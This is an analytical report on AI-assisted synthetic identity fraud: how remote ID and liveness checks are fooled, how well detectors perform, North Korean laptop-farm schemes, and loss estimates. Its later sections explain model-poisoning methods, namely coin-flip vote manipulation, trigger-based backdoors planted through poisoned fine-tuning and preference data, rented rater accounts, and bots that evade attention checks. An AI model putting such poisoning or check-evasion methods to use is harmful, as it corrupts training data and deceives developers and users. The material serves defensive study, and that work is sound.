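A fraudster can get a fake into this process through a presentation attack or an injection attack. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows a genuine camera a printed licence, a mask or a screen displaying someone's face. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds the software an image or video as though the camera had just captured it. According to Das and colleagues, attackers can do this through an upload page, a hijacked video stream or altered software.

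A fake made by photographing a screen often shows moiré patterns, wavy bands that appear when the screen's pixel grid overlaps with the camera's, and one made by photographing a printout may show the printer's dots. An injected image has neither, because nobody printed it or photographed it off a screen. According to Security Magazine, liveness checks work well when a user is in front of a camera but weren't built for input that arrives by another route.

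Better analysis of the picture can't fully solve this problem. A digital picture is a list of numbers, and software that examines only those numbers must give the same answer for two identical lists, even if one came from a camera and the other from an image generator. Most generated pictures still have faults that a detector can look for. But a fraudster could also inject a genuine old recording of a real person, which would contain no signs of AI for a detector to find. A firm needs evidence from outside the picture to establish where it came from and when it was made.

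A remote identity check can test whether the applicant is on camera live by setting a challenge they couldn't have predicted. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes two kinds of challenge, asking the applicant to perform certain facial actions and changing the colour of the phone's screen. If the screen flashes six colours in a row, each chosen at random from four, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. The software checks the colours reflected on the face, so an old recording would show the right sequence about once in 4,096 attempts.

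A live deepfake is harder to stop this way, because software that puts a false face over the fraudster's own can turn the false face when the fraudster turns. The software would also have to reproduce the coloured light on the false face without a noticeable delay.

Firms can also check the camera and the device. NIST recommends authenticating the camera sensor, protecting the connection between the phone and the firm's servers, and examining incoming files for signs of forgery. Vendors sell products for this called injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) explains that these products try to detect manipulated camera feeds, synthetic media and virtual devices before the face match.

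Remote identity checks are difficult to secure because the fraudster usually controls the phone and can alter a picture before sending it. A protected connection only prevents changes on the way to the firm.

Even a perfect device check would show only that a real camera took the picture. *IDSPACE* points out that a fraudster can print a forged document and photograph it through the firm's own app on an ordinary phone. The file then has clean metadata (details such as the time and device) and passes the integrity checks. A firm therefore needs document and liveness checks to stop fakes in front of the camera, as well as device checks to stop injected pictures.

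Testing is better established for presentation attacks than for injection attacks. NIST's guidelines require remote face checks to accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks in a test that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3. For documents, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, defines a false accept rate and "document liveness" (the presence of the original physical document) in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). Das and colleagues found that researchers studying digitally altered documents mostly use other measures, and that no common framework covers both kinds of attack. A product with a good liveness score may therefore not stop injected video.

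### Two kinds of error

A check can accept a fake or refuse a genuine applicant. The usual measure of accepted fakes is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER). Its counterpart for refused genuine applicants is BPCER, in which BP stands for "bona fide presentation":

APCER = fakes accepted ÷ all fakes presented

BPCER = genuine applicants refused ÷ all genuine applicants

Reports on document checks often use "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" for much the same things. Most systems give each application a score and refuse those on the wrong side of a threshold. A firm can lower either rate by moving the threshold, but this raises the other.

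Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them are fakes. The system has an APCER of 25% and a BPCER of 1%.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 99,900 | 98,901 | 999 |
| Fake | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98,926 | 1,074 |

Only 75 of the 1,074 refusals, or about 7%, are fakes. The other 999 are genuine customers, even though the system wrongly refuses only one genuine applicant in 100. The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 5,000 of the applicants were fakes, the same system would refuse 3,750 of them and 950 genuine people, so about 80% of refusals would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on collections that are mostly fakes, which makes a refusal look much more reliable than it would be at a bank.

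*Face Presentation Attack Detection* notes that fraudsters also work in private, where they can easily make repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Even at NIST's 7% limit, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Attempts with the same fake aren't independent, since the system may reject it for the same reason each time. A firm can also limit retries. But someone with a supply of invented people can use a different one for each attempt.

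Human review reduces the number of genuine people a firm turns away, but reviewers can also accept fakes that were initially refused. Suppose reviewers look at all 1,074 refusals and clear 90% of the genuine applicants, but also 40% of the fakes. The number of genuine people refused falls from 999 to about 100, while the number of fakes accepted rises from 25 to 55.

The value of review therefore depends on how well people recognise fakes. NIST requires firms to train the staff who compare faces, reassess them every year and include relatives and twins in the exercises. This training teaches reviewers to judge whether two pictures show the same person. It doesn't help when the licence and the selfie show the same generated face, because the reviewer has to notice that the face is artificial.

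### How well software detects forged documents

Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available models on kinds of forged cards the models had not seen. They took published layouts of identity documents, replaced the faces and text using generative tools, and printed 140 cards on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices, producing 560 pictures of fakes, and added 136 pictures of genuine documents. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of genuine documents each model rejected when the researchers set its threshold to accept only 1% of the fakes.

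| Model | Fakes accepted | Genuine refused | Genuine refused at 1% of fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Sunlight | 25.0% | 61.8% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 78.2% |

Each of the nine models accepted at least about a quarter of the fakes at its default setting. Stricter settings made the models unusable because, in the example with 100,000 applicants, even the best one would have to refuse about 73,000 genuine people to keep out 99 of the 100 fakes.

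These results mainly show how poorly detectors perform on kinds of forgery they weren't trained to detect. Sunlight was trained to find digital edits, but these fakes were printed cards. The Gemini and GPT models are general-purpose systems from 2025 with no special training for the task, so newer ones may do better. None of the nine models is a commercial identity-checking product, so the results don't measure how often fakes get past a bank.

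Detectors do much better on familiar identity cards. Das and colleagues describe a system that learned to check a new country's cards from those of just 50 people. Its average equal error rate was 3.1%, which is the error rate when the detector is set to accept the same share of fakes as it rejects of genuine cards. But the only fakes the researchers tested were printouts and pictures of screens.

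The DeepID challenge, in which 26 teams took part, tested detectors on injected images (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*). The organisers gave the teams pictures of invented identity cards, including versions in which AI tools had replaced the face or some of the text. They then tested each entry on more invented cards and on a private set of about 20,000 pictures of real documents, some of them altered. They scored entries with F1, a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

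| Entry | F1 on invented cards | F1 on real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (overall winner) | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Existing general-purpose detector | 0.807 | 0.662 |

The entry that was nearly perfect on invented cards came third on real ones. Performance dropped much less for Incode, an identity-checking company whose models had already trained on about 100,000 document images. Most of the difficulty with real documents probably came from ordinary handheld photography, because the detectors had trained on much cleaner pictures.

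Sunlight's team also noticed that the genuine training pictures happened to be saved at a higher JPEG quality than the altered ones. A detector could therefore have scored well by measuring compression, which may not differ between pictures from real customers and those from fraudsters. The team compressed its training pictures at random levels, which should have made this shortcut less useful, but its score still fell sharply on the real documents.

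No entry did better than chance on the most careful forgeries. The organisers made these by tuning an AI model on documents from the private set, changing a single field such as the surname or birth date, and blending the edges. One team added a rule to reject cards with impossible dates, along with other simple checks, but its overall score rose only from 0.706 to 0.709. A forger can easily avoid that rule by choosing a possible date. The data lookup is a better defence here, because a changed birth date shouldn't match the issuing agency's record, however well it is forged.

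In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document checkers, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The tests used IDs from Maryland and California and fakes supplied with the help of the department's own investigators. Only one of the seven products met both the department's goal for stopping fakes and its less demanding threshold for accepting genuine IDs.

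One of the six refused only 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine IDs but accepted more than 10% of the fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a real licence. The department withheld the error rates from an earlier round to avoid helping fraudsters. But an official called them "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

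Competitions for researchers suggest slow improvement. Their organisers rank entries by the share of genuine documents refused at three settings, which accept 10%, 5% and 1% of fakes:

score = 0.2 × BPCER(10%) + 0.3 × BPCER(5%) + 0.5 × BPCER(1%)

The score is the average share of genuine documents refused across three settings, with the strictest counting for half, so lower is better. The winner of the main track scored 40.5% in 2025 (Biometric Update, *PAD for ID cards improving gradually*) and 27.8% in 2026 (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026, *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports*). Even the 2026 winner refused more than a quarter of genuine documents on this average. The test documents may have differed between the two years, so some of the improvement may not be real.

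### How well software detects fake faces

Active liveness checks make the applicant do something, such as blink or move their head, while passive ones analyse an ordinary picture or video. Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive systems against presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives some of the results.

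The best passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3% and refused 4.8%. Another active system stopped every fake but refused about 6% of genuine users, just over the department's 5% limit.

Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit for refusing genuine users, but only one met the limit for accepting fakes. Vendors may have set their thresholds to suit businesses that worry more about losing customers than about fraud. Three of the six active systems were good enough at stopping fakes.

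How many fakes pass depends heavily on the product. In the Department of Homeland Security's previous liveness tests, described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system got 88% of them wrong.

Face matching gave the best results. Homeland Security tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Some of the weaker systems had trouble cropping the portrait from the ID. But good face matching does little against a synthetic identity, because the fraudster can make the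 ID portrait match the selfie.

### Why results get worse in use

Lighting alone can make a good liveness check unreliable. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on selfies from 634 volunteers, taken on three phone models. The study included no fakes and measured only how often the systems refused genuine people. The vendors had set them to refuse 1%. The researchers judged each system by its refusal rate on the phone where it did worst, with a limit of 3%.

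| Conditions | Systems within the 3% limit | Predicted refusals for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff helping | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Equally bright light, no help | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Very dim light, with staff helping | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system refused almost nobody in office light, but in dim light it refused 66% of iPhone users, 38% of Google phone users and 4% of Samsung users. It is less certain why more people were refused when no staff were there to help. The light in that test was equally bright but warmer and came from a different direction, which may have caused some of the extra refusals.

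A firm could loosen its threshold so that people in dim rooms can pass, but it would then probably accept more fakes too. Fraudsters can also choose to use dim lighting.

Genuine applicants also have to pass every step, so small error rates compound. If the document check, the liveness check and the face match each wrongly refused 5% of people, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 86% would pass all three (0.95³). SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that when Homeland Security evaluated 3,024 combinations of the three kinds of product, the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Three unrelated checks would produce that result if each refused about 23%. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and convenience.

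SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that firms need them. The 46% figure also probably overstates the problem, because many of the combinations include weak products that a careful firm wouldn't buy. The General Services Administration's trial of five systems may be closer to what customers experience, and there the median system still turned away 15% of genuine users.

Combining checks makes fraud harder, but more so for some fraudsters than others. Suppose a document check accepts 25% of forged licences and a liveness check accepts 5% of generated faces. A fraudster who uses both would succeed about 1.25% of the time. One who uses their own face has to fool only the document check, and would succeed 25% of the time, provided the data lookup doesn't catch the false details.

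A shortage of real documents makes it hard to predict how a product will perform. Privacy law limits the sharing of people's IDs, so researchers mostly train and test on imitations. Das and colleagues reviewed the main public datasets and found only one with material from real identity documents, and it contains small patches rather than whole cards. Developers can also train on public datasets, and later tests on the same data then overstate how well their products work.

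Synthetic documents can give misleading results even when they look right. *IDSPACE* found that fraud detectors gave different verdicts on an earlier synthetic set by the same team than on the documents it imitated. The paper's new method adjusts fonts, noise and image quality until detectors respond to the copies and the originals in the same way. With as few as two originals, it improved this agreement by 15% to 45% over other methods.

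Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the checks, which a fixed collection of old fakes can't reproduce. Das and colleagues describe a system that groups documents by how similar they look, without needing examples of each new kind of fraud. This can expose forgeries because a forger who makes many documents in the same way gives each of them the same small faults. On 20,448 Canadian IDs, the system found 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. The result shows that forgeries get past working systems and that a firm can find some of them by comparing applications with one another. The detectors' overall miss rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many other forgeries there were or how many of those the detectors caught.

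## How common is AI-assisted identity fabrication, and what is it used for?

Nobody has a reliable count of the fabricated identities in use, let alone of those made with AI. Court cases, credit records and AI companies' investigations provide much better evidence of what people do with them. Some people use them to borrow money they never repay, some to move the proceeds of crime, and others to get remote jobs they would otherwise be refused.

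### Borrowing and moving money

A fraudster can use one synthetic identity at several companies. Help Net Security's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* gives the example of a buy-now-pay-later loan, a phone contract that includes a handset, a credit card and an online betting account. Car loans carry the largest potential losses, probably because each approval is for a large sum.

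Fraudsters can keep using an invented identity even after missing payments. TransUnion, a US credit bureau, describes "credit washing", in which the fraudster claims that an identity thief ran up the debts. If the claim succeeds, the bad record is removed and the fraudster can borrow under that identity again. According to TransUnion, more than $31 billion in written-off debt disappeared from US credit reports in 2025. But that total covers all unusual removals, and real borrowers can make false claims too.

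Someone moving criminal proceeds needs only an account whose holder investigators can't find. No lender loses money, so this use hardly affects the loss figures. Criminals can also take over a real customer's account, which already has a normal history. The identity-checking company Entrust reported that such takeovers made up 52% of banking fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust*.

### North Korean remote workers

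North Korea raises money for its weapons programmes by having programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies. Hiring them may break sanctions law, so they hide their nationality. They use forged documents and paid helpers, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from 11 governments on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

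In a typical scheme, the worker applies under an American's name and gives the employer a US address for the company laptop. A helper there connects the laptop to the internet and sets it up so the worker can control it from abroad. The worker then appears to be logging in from an American home. Investigators call a house with many such laptops a laptop farm.

The scheme that Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped run used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The pair also set up shell companies to receive the IT workers' wages. The employers lost at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage, according to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026). One overseas participant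 had access to a defence contractor's systems for several weeks and obtained export-controlled technical data.

Two other sets of cases give an idea of the usual scale. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* covers Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who worked separately. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026) describes the charges against Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena.

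| Defendants | Period | US companies | Money raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | 2021–2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months, in prison |
| Knoot and Prince | 2020–2024 | Nearly 70 | Over $1.2 million | 18 months in prison each |
| Bostelle and Pena | 2019–2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | Charged in 2026 |

Together these schemes raised a little over $9 million in about seven years. The US Treasury estimates that North Korea's worker schemes made nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. At about $50,000 per company, as in the Wang case, that would take about 16,000 jobs in one year. The table leaves out other prosecutions, and many of the jobs may have been outside the United States. Even so, either investigators have found only a small part of the activity or the Treasury's estimate is too high. The activity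 hasn't stopped. In September 2026, officers targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

Most of these workers use stolen identities rather than fully synthetic ones. Knoot's workers, for example, had most of their wages reported to the tax authorities under a real American's name. But the workers add an invented career and sometimes an altered face, so the person the employer thinks it has hired doesn't exist. ITPro mentions an app that puts workers' faces into stolen identity documents, as well as software that disguises their accents in interviews.

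### What the workers use AI for

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how North Korean workers used Claude to invent work histories and project portfolios, tailor CVs to particular jobs and get help during coding tests. But about 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They asked for help with writing code and emails and understanding their colleagues. In one reconstructed example, a worker asks what a message about the "first picnic of the season" means.

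AI therefore seems to have helped these workers keep jobs more than get them. It may also increase what each identity earns. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Skadden, explains that coding assistants let one worker hold several jobs at once by producing mediocre but acceptable code for each.

Anthropic concluded that the workers couldn't write code or communicate professionally without Claude. But the 11 governments wrote in July 2026 that North Korean IT workers are often highly skilled. The two accounts may describe different people, because Anthropic sees only those who ask Claude for help, and the least skilled probably ask most often. It can also be hard to tell who is asking. OpenAI (2025) couldn't determine the locations or nationalities of the suspected North Korean workers whose accounts it banned.

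AI hasn't replaced human helpers. The FBI warned in an October 2026 notice, quoted by Greig, that North Koreans increasingly get jobs and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do the work for a fraction of the salary. Other freelancers send out applications or sit interviews. Americans earn money by appearing on camera, giving fingerprints and taking drug tests for the supposed employee.

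These stand-ins weaken one of the better defences against AI fakery. In 2025 the FBI advised employers to meet new staff in person where possible. This stops deepfakes, but a paid stand-in can still fool the employer. But helpers make the scheme more expensive. In the Wang case, they collected nearly $700,000, about 14% of the money raised. They also give investigators someone to arrest within the United States.

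### Where the $35 billion comes from

The most widely repeated figure for synthetic identity fraud, $35 billion in US losses in 2023, is a private company's estimate. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) credits it to FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform. The Federal Reserve repeats the figure in its guidance on generative AI, which can make it look official. In separate guidance, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that the scope of the problem "is not clear due to inadequate reporting".

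Other estimates differ widely. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* gives an earlier figure of $20 billion a year but notes that many experts think it too low. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years* reports that Socure, which sells identity checks, predicted in 2022 that losses would reach $5 billion in 2024. Deloitte's *Data point* predicts losses of at least $23 billion by 2030, which is up to a third less than FiVerity's figure for 2023.

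| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve guidance | Annual losses, around 2022 | $20 billion |
| FiVerity | Losses in 2023 | Over $35 billion |
| Socure | Forecast losses in 2024 | $5 billion |
| Deloitte | Forecast losses by 2030 | At least $23 billion |
| TransUnion | Potential losses to lenders, June 2026 | $2.4 billion |

Estimates can differ this much because no victim complains and lenders often record the losses as ordinary bad debt, so anyone estimating the total has to guess how much fraud lenders miss. Suppose lenders identify $1 billion of losses as synthetic identity fraud. The true total is $2 billion if they recognise half of the fraud, and $20 billion if they recognise one dollar in 20.

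Socure's forecast depends on a similar guess. It starts from the 124 million US households with a bank account and assumes a rate of 1% to 3%, so the choice of rate alone could triple the result. Several of these companies also sell fraud detection products, which gives them a reason to prefer high estimates. The estimates may still be right, but a buyer should want to see how they were calculated.

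### Potential losses and detected attacks

TransUnion's figure is the lowest in the table partly because it measures what lenders could lose. *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* describes the $2.4 billion as lenders' exposure to synthetic identities. If an invented person owes $20,000 on a car and is still making payments, the lender could lose $20,000 but hasn't lost anything yet. The figure also measures exposure on a single day, whereas the others cover a year.

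Exposure has fallen since 2023. PYMNTS's *Rise of Synthetic IDs Demands New Approaches to Identity* puts it at $1.9 billion in the middle of the pandemic, and TransUnion (2023) put it at nearly $3 billion in August 2023. By June 2026 it had fallen by about a fifth, although generative AI had improved greatly. TransUnion may have changed which loans it counts, lenders may have become more careful, or better fakes may have escaped detection. But the figures show no sign of an AI-driven surge in this kind of borrowing.

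Entrust's figures show rapid growth in attacks that use AI, though they cover only the identity checks it processed between September 2025 and September 2026. It detected 165% more deepfakes than in the previous year and 224% more injection attacks, which bypass the camera. It detected an average of one deepfake every three minutes, or about 175,000 over the year, up from about 66,000 the year before.

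Over the same period, document fraud as a whole fell by 19%, while what Entrust calls sophisticated document fraud rose by 1,870%, or almost 20-fold. If the overall total includes the sophisticated fakes, this growth started from a low base. They can't have been more than about 4% of the total a year earlier (0.81 ÷ 19.7), or there would now be more of them than fakes of all kinds. They could still be a serious problem, since they are presumably the hardest to catch.

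Entrust counts only the attacks it detected, so some of the increase could come from better detection. If its software went from catching 30% of deepfakes to 60%, the count would double even if fraudsters sent no more of them. The count would also rise if Entrust signed up more customers in risky industries. It leaves out any deepfakes that Entrust missed, so it doesn't show how many fraudsters succeeded.

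Singal (2026), in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*, reports Socure research suggesting that AI is expanding fraud by ordinary consumers. These people exploit genuine identities, so the research provides little evidence about invented ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports that complete synthetic identities sell for as little as $200 on dark web marketplaces. A single picture from OnlyFake cost $15, so most of the price may pay for the parts that are harder to generate. But $200 is the lowest price, and a low price doesn't show how many people buy the identities or whether they work.

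### How much is due to AI?

None of these loss totals separates identities made with AI from the rest, and the main kinds of fraud are older than AI tools. Prosecutors date the Bostelle and Pena scheme to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI catches typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. The full loss from a scheme that used AI therefore can't be attributed to AI alone.

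AI's contribution is easiest to see when a fake person only has to hold a conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. At one message every 30 seconds, the studio would have needed about 175 people typing eight hours a day.

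Even this studio hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. The North Korean schemes also pay people to appear on camera. Both operations suggest that AI is already a cheap substitute for writers but can't yet reliably replace people on camera.

A lender could better estimate AI's share of synthetic identity fraud by taking a random sample of written-off loans, checking whether each borrower exists, and examining the invented borrowers' documents for signs of AI. Suppose 50 borrowers in a sample of 1,000 were invented and 20 of them had used AI-generated documents. AI would then have played a part in 40% of the synthetic identity fraud, or 2% of the bad loans. The true share could be higher, since an examiner would miss the best fakes. Some of those 20 might have got their loans with documents made from an ordinary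 template, so the share of fraud that happened only because of AI could be lower.

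## How can fabricated identities be used against AI systems?

An AI developer usually assumes that each account belongs to a different person, that the people it pays do the work themselves, and that its customers are who they claim to be. Fabricated and borrowed identities undermine all three assumptions. AI companies report that rivals used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy their models, and journalists have found a black market in the accounts of people who train AI. The evidence that false raters could poison a model comes from experiments.

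### Votes as training data

Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and developers may later train on those votes. Users control only the prompt and the vote, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true or false statement depending on the result, then upvotes the answer if it is false and downvotes it if it is true.

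The coin flip matters because votes teach a model most when it could easily have answered either way. In a simplified version of this training, if the model gives the false answer with probability p, the average effect of a vote is proportional to:

p × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, roughly 25 times smaller. If a model almost never gives the false answer, the attacker has little to upvote. When Hillel and colleagues tried the prompt on GPT-5, it gave the false statement 43% of the time.

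They then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. One falsehood was that an animal called a wag lives in Africa. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% after it. Adding the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt raised this to 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. With false financial news, 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 34% to 73%, so the number of poisoned votes again seemed to matter more than their share.

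The multiple-choice results overstate the danger, though. When the researchers asked open questions about wags or the news, the model went back to its original answers, even after up to 2,000 poisoned votes. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But after just 200 poisoned votes for insecure code, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than they can add a claim that contradicts what it has learned.

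The training method also made a large difference. With direct preference optimisation, the effect was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to their main results, but they are much smaller.

A single user could cast all 200 votes, so the attack doesn't need false accounts unless the developer limits each user's influence. If only five votes per account counted, the attacker would need 40 accounts. If the developer also gave new accounts less weight, the attacker would have to keep 40 invented people active for months. Hillel and colleagues attacked models without such limits, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

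Capping each user's votes discards most of the feedback from the heaviest users, and a trust score based on account age excludes feedback from newcomers. Both also require the developer to record who cast each vote, so feedback can't be anonymous. Discarding votes on answers that the prompt dictated would be less intrusive, and it would lose little ordinary feedback because few users write out both possible answers in advance. But an attacker could look for subtler prompts.

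### Hired raters who poison preferences

Developers also pay people to compare a model's answers. A dishonest rater can choose the harmful answer whenever a trigger phrase appears in the prompt and rate honestly the rest of the time. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* credits Rando and Tramèr with showing in 2024 that poisoned preferences could plant a backdoor this way. Researchers then mostly studied one stage of training at a time.

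The 2026 paper examines attacks that poison both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data used afterward. Preference training on clean data had disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, which made the fine-tuning attack look harmless. The table shows how often the trigger produced harmful answers in Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, after both stages.

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success |
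|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples means changing only about 22 of 4,500. On its own that achieved nothing, but it made the poisoned preferences more effective. The paper calls this the "single-attacker illusion", because a developer who tests each stage separately would underestimate the risk. (Its comparison of equal budgets is rough, since it adds percentages of two different datasets.)

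Results were more mixed for the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. It worked on the larger models, but not on the smallest, when combined with poisoned fine-tuning examples.

Poisoned fine-tuning examples and poisoned ratings reinforced each other when they shared a trigger. When separate attackers used different triggers, each attack had its own effect and the later one dominated. One person who writes fine-tuning examples under one name and rates answers under another is therefore more dangerous than two unconnected attackers. A company that vets its writers and raters separately might never notice that one person is doing both jobs.

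Developers can avoid the problem in some subjects by having a program score the answers. The paper describes this kind of training as essentially immune to poisoned preferences, because no outsider supplies any. It works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result, but not for tone or judgement.

### Who is doing the work?

These experiments assume that an attacker can get hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* suggests that this isn't hard. Its reporters investigated Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, where people write and rate material for training AI. Outlier pays far more in Europe and North America than in Kenya or India, so workers in poorer countries buy or rent accounts registered in richer ones.

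A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account for a reporter posing as a resident of Spain. The account would be in the reporter's name, and the man would connect through a Spanish home internet address to hide his location from Outlier. He needed only the reporter's details, a code sent to a Spanish phone and a photo of an ID. The reporter did not send the photo. The man said he opened ten such accounts a day, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

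Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups have offered these accounts and that about 40 of the groups have been removed. Some sellers are thieves. When AlgorithmWatch tried to buy an account for $70, the seller demanded another $30, then another $50, and never delivered the account.

Checking the ID more carefully wouldn't help in these cases, because the person on file is real. As with North Korean remote workers, the check confirms that someone exists but not who is doing the work. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also watches for suspicious behaviour. These measures seem to have some effect, as one man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

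These workers want the higher wage, and one stressed that good work keeps an account open. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they want to poison a model, but a saboteur could use the same market. The blog post *AI Management* (2025) quotes a report in the magazine Inc. in which a former contributor to a Scale AI project for Google said there was "no authentication at the beginning". Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data.

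Stricter vetting also harms honest workers. According to Briefly, Scale AI has restricted users from some countries, which shuts out everyone who lives there. Vetting also creates a store of personal data that can leak. Workers have sued the AI start-up Mercor for collecting and exposing their data, according to Bindley's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026).

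### Automated respondents

A false rater can be a program. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that fills in surveys as an invented American. It picks the person's age, race, income, education and home state at random, in proportions based on census estimates. A language model then answers in character, using a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. The program types one key at a time, makes and corrects typos, and pauses for as long as such a person might need to read the question.

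A program posing as invented people passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Its invented people also differed in plausible ways. Those with postgraduate degrees named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, while those who hadn't finished high school named 30%.

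Westwood studied opinion surveys, but AI researchers recruit raters from the same kinds of platform. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, and 100 of them had collected written answers from online workers. Among those, 58 had used the workers to evaluate a model's output and 38 to train models. The most common platforms were Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

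It is much less clear how often automated respondents turn up in practice, and two preprints give very different figures. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* examined 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found signs of automation in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged responses were poor and looked like the work of old-fashioned scripts. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform. Known humans failed 2.4% of the time, so if the tests caught every AI agent, the true share of agents would range from roughly 4% to 40%.

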